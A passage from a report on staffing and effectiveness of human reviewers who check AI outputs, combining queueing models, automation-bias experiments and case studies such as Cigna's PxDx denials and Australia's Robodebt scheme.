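Reviewers miss more errors when they spend less time on each output. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of work that AI drafts and people check, assumes that each extra minute of review catches a fixed share of the remaining errors, apart from some that no review would find. If the office's reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors in five minutes, and could catch all of them given enough time, then on this assumption they would catch 57 per cent in 3.5 minutes and 45 per cent in 2.5. About 12 per cent of the office's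 referrals are wrong. If that share stays the same during the fault, the number of wrong outputs that reviewers see doubles, from about 7 to 14 an hour. If review time also falls from five minutes to 3.5, the number they miss almost triples, from about 2 to 6 an hour.

The curve is assumed, and the real one could be flatter or steeper. If reviewers normally spend the last minute writing a note that nobody reads, cutting that minute does not make the review worse. An office should find out how its reviewers use their time before it sets an emergency pace.

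### How a queue changes what people check

Reviewers can also respond to a queue by skipping some checks altogether. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, judges how likely it is to be wrong and then decides how long to spend on it. The reviewer checks a draft only if its chance of error is above

θ / (κ × K)

where θ (theta) is the cost of using reviewer time, including the delay to everything else in the queue, κ (kappa) is how quickly a review finds errors and K is the loss from an error that gets through. When the queue gets longer, θ rises. The threshold rises with it, so more drafts pass without a check, and the reviewer spends less time on the rest.

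In the worked example, risky drafts become more common but nothing else about the workflow changes. The threshold for checking a draft rises from a 10.6 per cent chance of error to 32.9 per cent, so a reviewer would check a draft with a 20 per cent chance of error before the change but not after it. The time spent checking a draft with a 50 per cent chance of error falls from about 46 minutes to 13.

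This happens well before the team is overloaded. Utilisation in the example rises only from 50 to 62 per cent. The reviewer is minimising the total cost given the queue, not being lazy or biased. A manager who sees reviewers skipping checks should therefore look at the workload before blaming them. The figures come from invented parameters, and the model treats the team as a single server, so it shows how the mechanism works but cannot predict how far a real team's threshold would move.

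Missed errors can also add to the load. In normal conditions, about two wrong outputs an hour get past the office's reviewers. If each one came back as a complaint that took the same team an hour to resolve, the offered load would rise from 5 to about 7.2, which is more than seven reviewers can handle. An office that sends complaints to another department would not see this increase in its own figures, though it would still pay for the work. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend tracking cases after they leave review and including the time spent on later corrections in each case's handling time.

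### When a decision cannot wait

For some decisions, a late review is useless. An AI agent, software that carries out actions itself, might send a payment that the bank can recall for only ten minutes. In *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for building controls into such agents, oversight is effective only if the expected wait, calculated with the M/M/c queue, is shorter than the time in which the action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the organisation has to add reviewers, change which actions it sends for review or block that type of action.

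When no reviewer is free in time, Besanson's default is to refuse the action. Letting it go ahead would leave the system without human oversight whenever the team was busy. Refusal is a safe default for a suspicious payment, but not for an urgent delivery of medicine. If an AI system proposes to stop someone's benefit and nobody reviews the proposal in time, refusing the action means the benefit continues.

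Comparing the time limit with the average wait can leave the office with too few reviewers. Suppose its cases had a ten-minute limit. With six reviewers, the average case waits 2.9 minutes and takes five to review, for a total of 7.9 minutes. But a case that takes five minutes to review must be started within five minutes, and 22 per cent of cases wait longer than that, so up to 104 of the 480 daily cases would expire. About 21 would expire with seven reviewers, and about 4 with eight. These figures are somewhat high, because expired cases leave the queue and make room for others. The office should still choose the share of cases it is willing to let expire and staff for that.

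### Limiting what enters review

Hiring may not be a lasting solution if the workload keeps growing. With seven reviewers, the office can handle 40 per cent more referrals before it is overloaded. If referrals grew by 30 per cent a year, it would reach that point in about 15 months. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that at this growth rate, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years.

For institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices and journals, *Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting the intake instead. An institution caps the total time its reviewers spend, say at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. Since nobody has to hurry to clear the queue, each case can get a proper review. The cap doesn't stop the backlog from growing, so the institution also has to limit submissions by giving each person an allowance. Submissions above the allowance,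 or unusually long and complex ones, face an extra hurdle. The system identifies complex submissions by automatically counting features such as pages and claims, without judging their content.

As an example of a hurdle, the paper describes making a person with verified identity wait at an office, for as long as 16 hours if the submission is very complex. Few institutions seem likely to adopt this, and the paper doesn't recommend it in this form. Waiting is much harder for people who are disabled, live far away or cannot afford to take time off, while a rich company can pay others to wait. Delays may also breach a legal right to a timely decision, and AI can rewrite a submission to stay just below the limits. Where waiting would be too burdensome, the paper suggests quotas or lotteries, which also turn people away.

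The likely benefit is modest. In a simulation with 100,000 combinations of assumed values, the full scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. The advantage disappeared in most cases if applicants learned to get around the complexity score within about six years. These results depend on assumed growth rates, including a 10 to 40 per cent annual rise in the time each review takes, for which the paper has no direct evidence. When the time per review stayed constant, limiting submissions was enough to prevent overload for the full 30 years. Simple limits per person therefore look more promising than the complexity score.

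A journal or patent office could try such limits more easily than a benefits agency, whose applicants have a right to apply. But any deployer can limit how fast its AI system works. During the fault, the office refers 20 per cent of its cases. If it let the AI process only 350 applications an hour instead of 600, referrals would fall to 70 an hour, which seven reviewers can handle. The other 250 applications would have to wait for the AI, so the total delay would be no shorter. But the shortage would stay visible, and the pressure to rush reviews would be removed.

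### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume that cases arrive independently and at a steady rate. In practice, many people apply just before a deadline, and one software fault can produce hundreds of similar referrals. An event such as a power cut may also cause vehicles in a fleet to request help at the same time.

Predictable peaks are the easiest to handle. Suppose the office receives 40 referrals an hour for half the day and 80 for the other half. The average is still 60, but with seven reviewers, the average wait in the busy half would approach 13 minutes if that half lasted long enough. With five reviewers in the quiet half and nine in the busy half, the average wait would be about a minute or less throughout, for the same number of staff hours. The office should calculate its staffing separately for each part of the day.

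Unpredictable surges need a larger margin. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) replaces the square root with

spare reviewers = δ × λ^((α + 1)/2)

where δ (delta) sets the level of service and α (alpha) reflects how quickly the variation in arrivals grows with volume. When α is 0, this is the square-root rule. When α is 1, spare capacity has to grow in step with the workload. If the office needs two spare reviewers for 60 referrals an hour, it needs about 7 for 600 when α is 0, 12 when it is 0.5 and 20 when it is 1. The office can estimate α from its own records of hourly referrals. If it has none, assuming 57 reviewers are enough for the full caseload would be optimistic.

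Reviewers also differ in speed. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) notes that the basic Erlang C model has only one type of server. If two of the seven reviewers are new and take ten minutes a case, the team can complete 72 cases an hour instead of 84. Six experienced reviewers could do the same, so the average wait will be closer to three minutes than to one. The formula also ignores differences in accuracy, and the fastest reviewer may be the least careful.

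Waiting times depend on the spread of review times as well as the average. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual work, which averages an hour and varies little, with AI-assisted work, which averages 51 minutes but occasionally takes much longer because an error has to be corrected later. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual work and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted work. The AI-assisted wait is shorter only when tasks arrive often enough to keep the manual team busy more than about 76 per cent of the time.

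Finally, reviewers hurry when the queue is long and may slow down when they are tired. If the average review took six minutes in the afternoon instead of five, the offered load would rise to 6 and the average wait with seven reviewers would go from 0.8 to 3.7 minutes. An office that has timed only a few simple cases on a quiet morning could easily be wrong about the average review time by a minute. It should also time reviews on busy days, and repeat the calculation with a longer review time before deciding how many people to hire.

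## How well reviewers catch AI errors

The staffing calculations so far assume that reviewers correct 70 per cent of the wrong outputs they see, which is probably optimistic for many tasks. When researchers deliberately gave people wrong AI advice, people still reached the right answer in between a fifth and two thirds of cases. At the lower rate, the office in the running example would correct about 12 errors a day instead of 40.

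### Physicians with a failing AI system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI system stops working properly. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's help. The researchers told them the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the study fell from 90 per cent on the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, and finally zero on the last ten.

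Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Since the AI was always wrong in the last block, participants could be right only by rejecting its answer, so 58 per cent is also their detection rate. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Those first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the final answers. On balance, seeing the AI's answer led people to give up correct judgements.

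The participants also did worse in the first block than the AI would have done alone. It would have got 90 per cent right, nine points more than they did. They must have overturned about a tenth of its correct classifications even if they never caught its one error, and more if they did.

Only six participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. As the AI got worse, they lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the system.

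The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers also mismatched the sound and picture there. Real malfunctions may be subtler, and physicians normally know more about a patient than one recording reveals. But the participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so physicians on a busy ward could easily do worse.

### Harsh marks and biased recommendations

Heart murmurs are hard to hear, which might explain some of the physicians' errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that difficulty by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that should have received an 8, and others saw work that should have received a 2. The mark was labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system.

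When the suggested mark of 5 was too low and came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were still an average of 1.4 points from the correct mark. With the AI label, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent, larger. When the 5 was too high, the average gap was 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the label made no significant difference. Even with the answers marked for them, teachers removed only about half or less of a three-point error.

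Teachers who thought the AI was competent tended to leave its harsh marks unchanged. The effect was stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. A manager who picks the keenest AI users as reviewers may therefore not get the best reviewers.

If benefit reviewers behave like the teachers, they would defer most to the AI when it wrongly refuses someone, which is the most harmful error. This is only a possibility, because each teacher marked just one exercise and no real student was affected. An agency could check by separately measuring how often reviewers catch wrong refusals and wrong awards.

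Reviewers can also disagree with an AI system often and still let its worst errors through. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. A third decided alone, a third had recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had recommendations from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

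Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The recommendations still changed who got chosen. People deciding without AI somewhat favoured women, those using the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those using the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians.

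A high override rate is therefore no evidence of a high detection rate. Reviewers may be overriding incorrect outputs, correct ones, or following their own preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The stakes were a few euros and the job was adding up numbers, so real recruiters might take more care, though they would also face more pressure from their employer.

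### Experience, and the difference between noticing and correcting

Some of the clearest measurements of how wrong advice affects reviewers come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents received correct or deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk when deciding how to manage breast imaging cases.

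| Task and reviewers | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram ratings, inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Mammogram ratings, moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammogram ratings, very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Managing breast imaging cases, residents | 84% | 67% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so a test without AI errors would have shown hardly any difference between them. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Two inexperienced radiologists who each catch 20 per cent of errors would together catch 36 per cent if they made their mistakes independently, still fewer than one very experienced radiologist would catch. For such a task, an employer should probably spend money on experience before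 adding reviewers.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern with nine readers of brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 per cent, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change. But experience made no difference in the heart sound experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a detection rate from one workplace is a poor guide to the rate in another.

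A reviewer who notices an error may still leave it in place. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted and 10 per cent of the correct outputs, but they revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings when the AI was wrong, compared with 17 per cent when it was right. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found the same gap between doubting an output and correcting it in a group of mostly nurses, who trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. More reviewers will not close this gap, but it might help to make corrections easier to record or to require reviewers to pass on any output they doubt.

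### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One group of researchers found both effects with the same experimental design:

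| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This supports selective referral. The AI in the running example is right in 98 per cent of all cases but only 88 per cent of those it refers. A reviewer who would be right 93 per cent of the time would probably improve the referred cases and could well make the others worse.

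Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors are likely. Both analyses also mix accuracy with other measures of performance, so neither provides a detection rate.

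Explaining the AI's reasoning to reviewers has produced mixed results. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, whereas the 2026 analysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *From model failure to system harm* describes an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that explanations were associated with better joint performance when people also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, but telling reviewers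 how their cases turned out is easy enough to be worth trying.

### Time per case, caseload and length of shift

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists time to assess outputs as a condition for real oversight, but finding out how many minutes are enough is much harder.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured both reading time and accuracy with a real AI system. Three breast radiologists shared 758 mammograms, each of which got two independent readings without AI and, after a six-week break, two more with it. With AI, the average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. The share of cancers caught fell from 81 to 75 per cent, but the number of healthy women recalled also fell, from 124 to 53. The AI's output could have caused both changes, so the study does not establish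 that slower reading would have caught the missed cancers. It does show that review can become faster and less sensitive at the same time, so a manager should not treat the saved time as a pure gain.

The most direct test of effort used an AI reviewer instead of people. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked AI-written briefs against company accounts and could look up a limited number of lines. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup added 32 points and each later one added 8 or 9, so the rate of return, which the paper describes as falling, dropped after the first lookup and then held steady. The figures are rough because each level had only 25 faulty drafts, and people may behave differently. Still, a human reviewer who checks the most suspicious item first could show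 the same pattern, with the first minute the most productive and each later minute still useful.

Studies of people working without AI also suggest that having more time helps. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, note that people who have to hurry become worse at deciding whether two photographs show the same face. This supports the direction of the curve assumed in the previous section, but not its shape.

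Evidence on caseload and shift length is weaker still. The heart sound experiment had 40 cases with a break in the middle, the teachers marked one exercise, and neither study tested fatigue. The radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient after 162 cases in a day is a single example. None of this justifies a limit of 30 files a day over one of 20 or 50, so an organisation needs to compare its own reviewers' accuracy early and late in the day.

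If accuracy declines over the day, rotating people may be better than hiring more. Suppose the office's reviewers correct 80 per cent of errors in the morning and 60 per cent in the afternoon, for an average of 70. If the office trained twice as many people and each reviewed for half a day, it might keep the rate near 80 per cent and correct 46 errors a day instead of 40, with the same number of review hours. This works only if the decline comes from reviewing rather than the time of day, and if the staff have other useful work to do when they aren't reviewing.

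### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched a series of images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect, and it is hard to eliminate.

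Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and may also stop searching sooner. They do not become worse at telling targets from other things.

These findings come from searches without AI, and the results with AI are less clear. Kokje and colleagues asked 78 people to compare pairs of faces with AI advice. Depending on the condition, half, a tenth or a twentieth of the pairs showed different people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions, but the last one contained only two such pairs. The AI was wrong in three of 40 cases in every condition, so the experiment varied the rate of mismatched faces but not the rate of AI errors. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier study that is more relevant to AI errors. After a round in which the AI was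 always right and people received feedback on their performance, they relied on it more and made more mistakes when it was wrong.

The mammogram study gives another indirect comparison. Half of the women in it had cancer, and radiologists working without AI caught 81 per cent of the cancers. The hospital's original readers, who saw the same images among ordinary screening cases where cancer is rare, had caught 61 per cent. Rarity may explain only part of the gap, because the original readers were different people, had access to more of the patient's history and raised far fewer false alarms.

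The rarity of errors gives the office another reason to refer cases selectively. Its reviewers see errors in 12 per cent of referred cases, compared with 2 per cent if they reviewed every case. If the office doubled its referrals and they then contained three quarters of all errors, the share of referred cases with errors would fall to 7.5 per cent. Reviewers would see 72 errors instead of 58, but if this lower share reduced their detection rate from 70 to 56 per cent, they would correct no more errors than before.

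*Flow-by-Flow* cites work by Bastani and Cachon, who find that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI system becomes more accurate. This makes intuitive sense, since someone who skips checks on a nearly perfect system will seldom face consequences.

Feedback can help or harm people's detection of rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with blood cells and road hazards in which people became too reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback, presumably because it taught them how rare the targets were. In other experiments, a short session with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report them, and this lasted when they returned to searches with few targets and no feedback. An office could try the same thing with a ten-minute practice set with many AI errors. It should also watch for false alarms, because people who are more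 willing to report errors will report some that do not exist.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Two independent reviewers who each catch 70 per cent of errors would together catch 91 per cent, for the same reason as with the two biometric checks described earlier. More generally, if the first reviewer catches a share d of the errors, and the second catches a share q of those the first missed, together they catch

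d + (1 − d) × q

The reviewers are independent only if q equals d, meaning that the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. That is unlikely when both see the same AI output. Suppose half of the wrong outputs come with a convincing but false reason, and each reviewer catches 50 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest, an average of 70 per cent. The pair catches 75 per cent of the convincing errors and 99 per cent of the others, or 87 per cent overall. If each reviewer caught 40 per cent of the convincing errors and all of the others, the pair would catch 82 per cent. If the same 30 per cent of errors fooled every reviewer, the pair would catch 70 per cent, the same as one reviewer alone.

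In the mammogram study, the second radiologist did not know what the first had decided, and two radiologists discussed every mammogram that either had flagged. But both saw the AI's verdict, and the AI on its own caught only 69 per cent of cancers. In the first reading, radiologists changed 66 mammograms from suspicious to clear after seeing the verdict, and 25 of those women had cancer. In the second reading, they changed 102, and 32 of those women had cancer. After discussion, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without AI and caught 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. Keeping the two readers apart could not prevent this, because the AI influenced both of them.

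The AI system's threshold was suited to ordinary screening, so it made the radiologists more cautious about recalling women in a group where half had cancer. In ordinary screening, the fall in false alarms would matter more. The study shows that two people given the same advice tend to change their decisions in the same direction, not that AI makes double reading worse overall.

Reviewers who use different methods should overlap less in the errors they miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems over them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when several checkers work on one document. If people behave similarly, a deployer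 should have the second reviewer work differently from the first, for instance by giving that person the original file without the AI's answer. This takes longer, because the reviewer has to reach a decision from scratch, but it makes the two reviewers less likely to miss the same errors.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

The heart sound experiment tested the EDPS's suggestion that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Overall, the group that did this was no more accurate than the group that saw the AI's answer from the start, and in the last block it was less accurate, at 52 per cent against 65. This difference is weak evidence that the method does harm, because each group had only 24 people and that block had mismatched pictures. But an organisation should not count on the method to raise its detection rate.

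The method failed because the physicians changed their first answers, not because those answers were bad. When a reviewer's first answer disagrees with the AI's output, an office could have a colleague who has seen neither decide the case. This would keep the information the physicians discarded, though the experiment did not test it.

Recording a view would also require more staff. If it added two minutes to a five-minute review, the office's offered load would rise from 5 to 7, and it would need nine or ten reviewers on duty instead of seven, not counting the colleague's time. Schlicker and colleagues think the practice may help people keep their diagnostic skills, which could justify some of the extra staffing even if accuracy stays the same.

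### What extra reviewers are worth

An eighth reviewer who does the same five-minute reviews on the same referrals shortens the queue but catches no more errors. To catch more, the office has to use the extra time, either to refer more cases or to review each one better. The number of errors it corrects in a day is

E × s × d

where E is the number of errors the AI makes, s is the share of them that reaches reviewers and d is the detection rate. At present this is 96 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 40.

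Doubling referrals to 960 a day would raise s to 0.75, and the office would correct about 50 errors (96 × 0.75 × 0.7). The offered load would double to 10, which requires about 13 reviewers on duty. Raising the detection rate to 90 per cent instead would correct about 52 errors (96 × 0.6 × 0.9) with no extra referrals. If each review then took 7.5 minutes, the load would rise to 7.5, and the office would need about ten reviewers for a similar wait.

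To decide whether a change is worthwhile, let m be the extra reviewer-days it takes each day, n the extra errors it corrects, w the cost of a reviewer-day and C the cost of an error. The change pays off if

n × C > m × w, which is the same as C / w > m / n

Doubling referrals takes six more reviewer-days and corrects ten more errors, so it pays off if an error costs more than 6/10, or 0.6, of a reviewer-day. The same calculation for other changes gives:

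| Change | Errors corrected a day | Extra reviewers on duty | Break-even cost of an error, in reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the referrals | 50 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Reviews of 7.5 minutes, if detection rises to 90% | 52 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Reviews of 7.5 minutes, if detection rises to 84% | 48 | 3 | 0.4 |
| A second reviewer for every referral, fully independent | 52 | 6 | 0.5 |
| A second reviewer who catches 30% of the first one's misses | 46 | 6 | 1.2 |

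The 84 per cent figure comes from the curve assumed in the previous section. On that curve, reaching 90 per cent would take about 9.6 minutes per review and 12 or 13 reviewers, almost as many as doubling the referrals would need. Of the options in the table, longer reviews look like the best use of money, but only if reviewers use the extra time to look for errors. The office could test this before it hires anyone by giving some reviewers 7.5 minutes per review for a few weeks and comparing their results on seeded errors.

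Adding one reviewer would help less than these larger changes might suggest. With an eighth reviewer at the same utilisation, each review could last about 5.7 minutes. On the assumed curve, detection would rise to 75 per cent and the office would correct nearly three more errors a day.

A reviewer-day costs the office about €690, including leave and other paid time away from reviews. Doubling referrals is therefore worthwhile if an error costs more than about €410, so it is only just worthwhile at the €500 assumed earlier. If an error costs only the €50 that the office itself spends on a complaint, none of the changes in the table is worthwhile.

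That calculation leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers overturn. If they overturn 1 per cent of them, as assumed earlier, doubling the referrals adds about five new errors a day, which cancels almost half of the gain. The break-even rises to 1.1 reviewer-days, or about €760, and the change no longer pays. If reviewers overturned a tenth of correct outputs, as the physicians did at best with the 90 per cent accurate AI, the extra referrals would create about 47 errors and correct ten. An office should therefore know how often its reviewers overturn correct outputs before it sends them more cases.

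Better reviewing also cannot catch the 38 errors that the office does not refer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, suggests that selecting cases and reviewing them matter about equally. When the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected rose from 60 to 100 per cent, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target rose from 17 to 21 with AI flags alone, and from 24 to 27 with both AI flags and ordinary review. Raising the AI's error detection rate by the same amount had almost the same effect.

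Switching to a different AI system may reduce the number of reviewers needed more than any change to the review process. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two of them had almost the same accuracy without human help, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To raise accuracy to 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's cases but only 29.6 per cent of the second's. At 4,800 cases a day and five minutes per review, the second system would need almost five fewer reviewers.

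## What happened where people reviewed AI decisions

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can count the errors reviewers miss. Organisations that use software for real decisions rarely have such a count, and few publish how many reviewers they have or how long reviewers spend on each case. Some of the best-documented deployments are in health insurance, welfare, content moderation, breast screening and child protection. Important figures are missing for all of them, but these deployments give some idea of why oversight fails and when it works.

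### Health insurance claims at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for common tests. The program has a list of the diagnoses that justify each test. If the diagnosis on the bill is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If not, a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, signs the denial.

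ProPublica, which investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum, found internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. According to a company spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

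Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Five-minute reviews would take 25,000 hours, or about 100 doctors working six hours every working day for about two months.

Cigna had a financial reason not to hire more reviewers. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for a denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor review the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars, so the company used to pay many cheap claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A proper review of each denial would probably have cost more than that, so adding the test would save money only if doctors hardly looked at the claims.

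The doctors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so the doctors were unlikely to hear about most of their errors. One patient who appealed, himself a physician, had been denied coverage for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and the patient won only when an outside reviewer examined his records, seven months after the test.

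Cigna disputes ProPublica's account. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks this way, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Doctors' offices can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

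The 94 per cent figure covers claims that no doctor needs to see, so it does not show how carefully doctors review the rest, and a limit of 50 claims per batch does not set a minimum time for each claim. Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and involves no AI. Even if that is true, a doctor who signs its denials has the same job as someone who reviews an AI system's outputs. It is still not known how many of the denials were wrong, or how often a doctor overrode the program and approved payment.

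Patients sued in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this condition because doctors used it. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also thought that doctors could not oversee the algorithm if they spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged. But at that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

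The case also shows how hard it is for an outsider to prove that a particular decision had no real review. Cigna produced evidence that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Those three plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, and the judge dismissed their complaints about the program. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same difficulty in suits against other insurers.

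In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026, names two remaining plaintiffs. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the two plaintiffs can represent other patients, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

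### Welfare debts in Australia

Unlike Cigna, which at least formally kept a doctor in the process, Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the reviewer from most cases. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to look for overpaid benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months while unemployed, would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Unless they could show otherwise, they might have to repay the benefits.

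Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. At its peak, the scheme sent out about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find old payslips and prove the calculation wrong. Checking cases at that rate the old way would have taken about 50 times as many staff.

The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report and considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

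Robodebt used a fixed arithmetic rule rather than AI, so it made the same mistake whenever the same conditions occurred. Anyone who checked a few files of people with irregular earnings could have found the fault. An AI system's errors usually vary more from case to case, so reviewers need a larger sample to find them.

Besides more reviewers, Robodebt needed somebody with the authority to stop it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way had no legal basis, but the scheme went ahead. Thousands of extra reviewers would have made little difference if they had been told to apply the same average.

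### Content moderation in the EU

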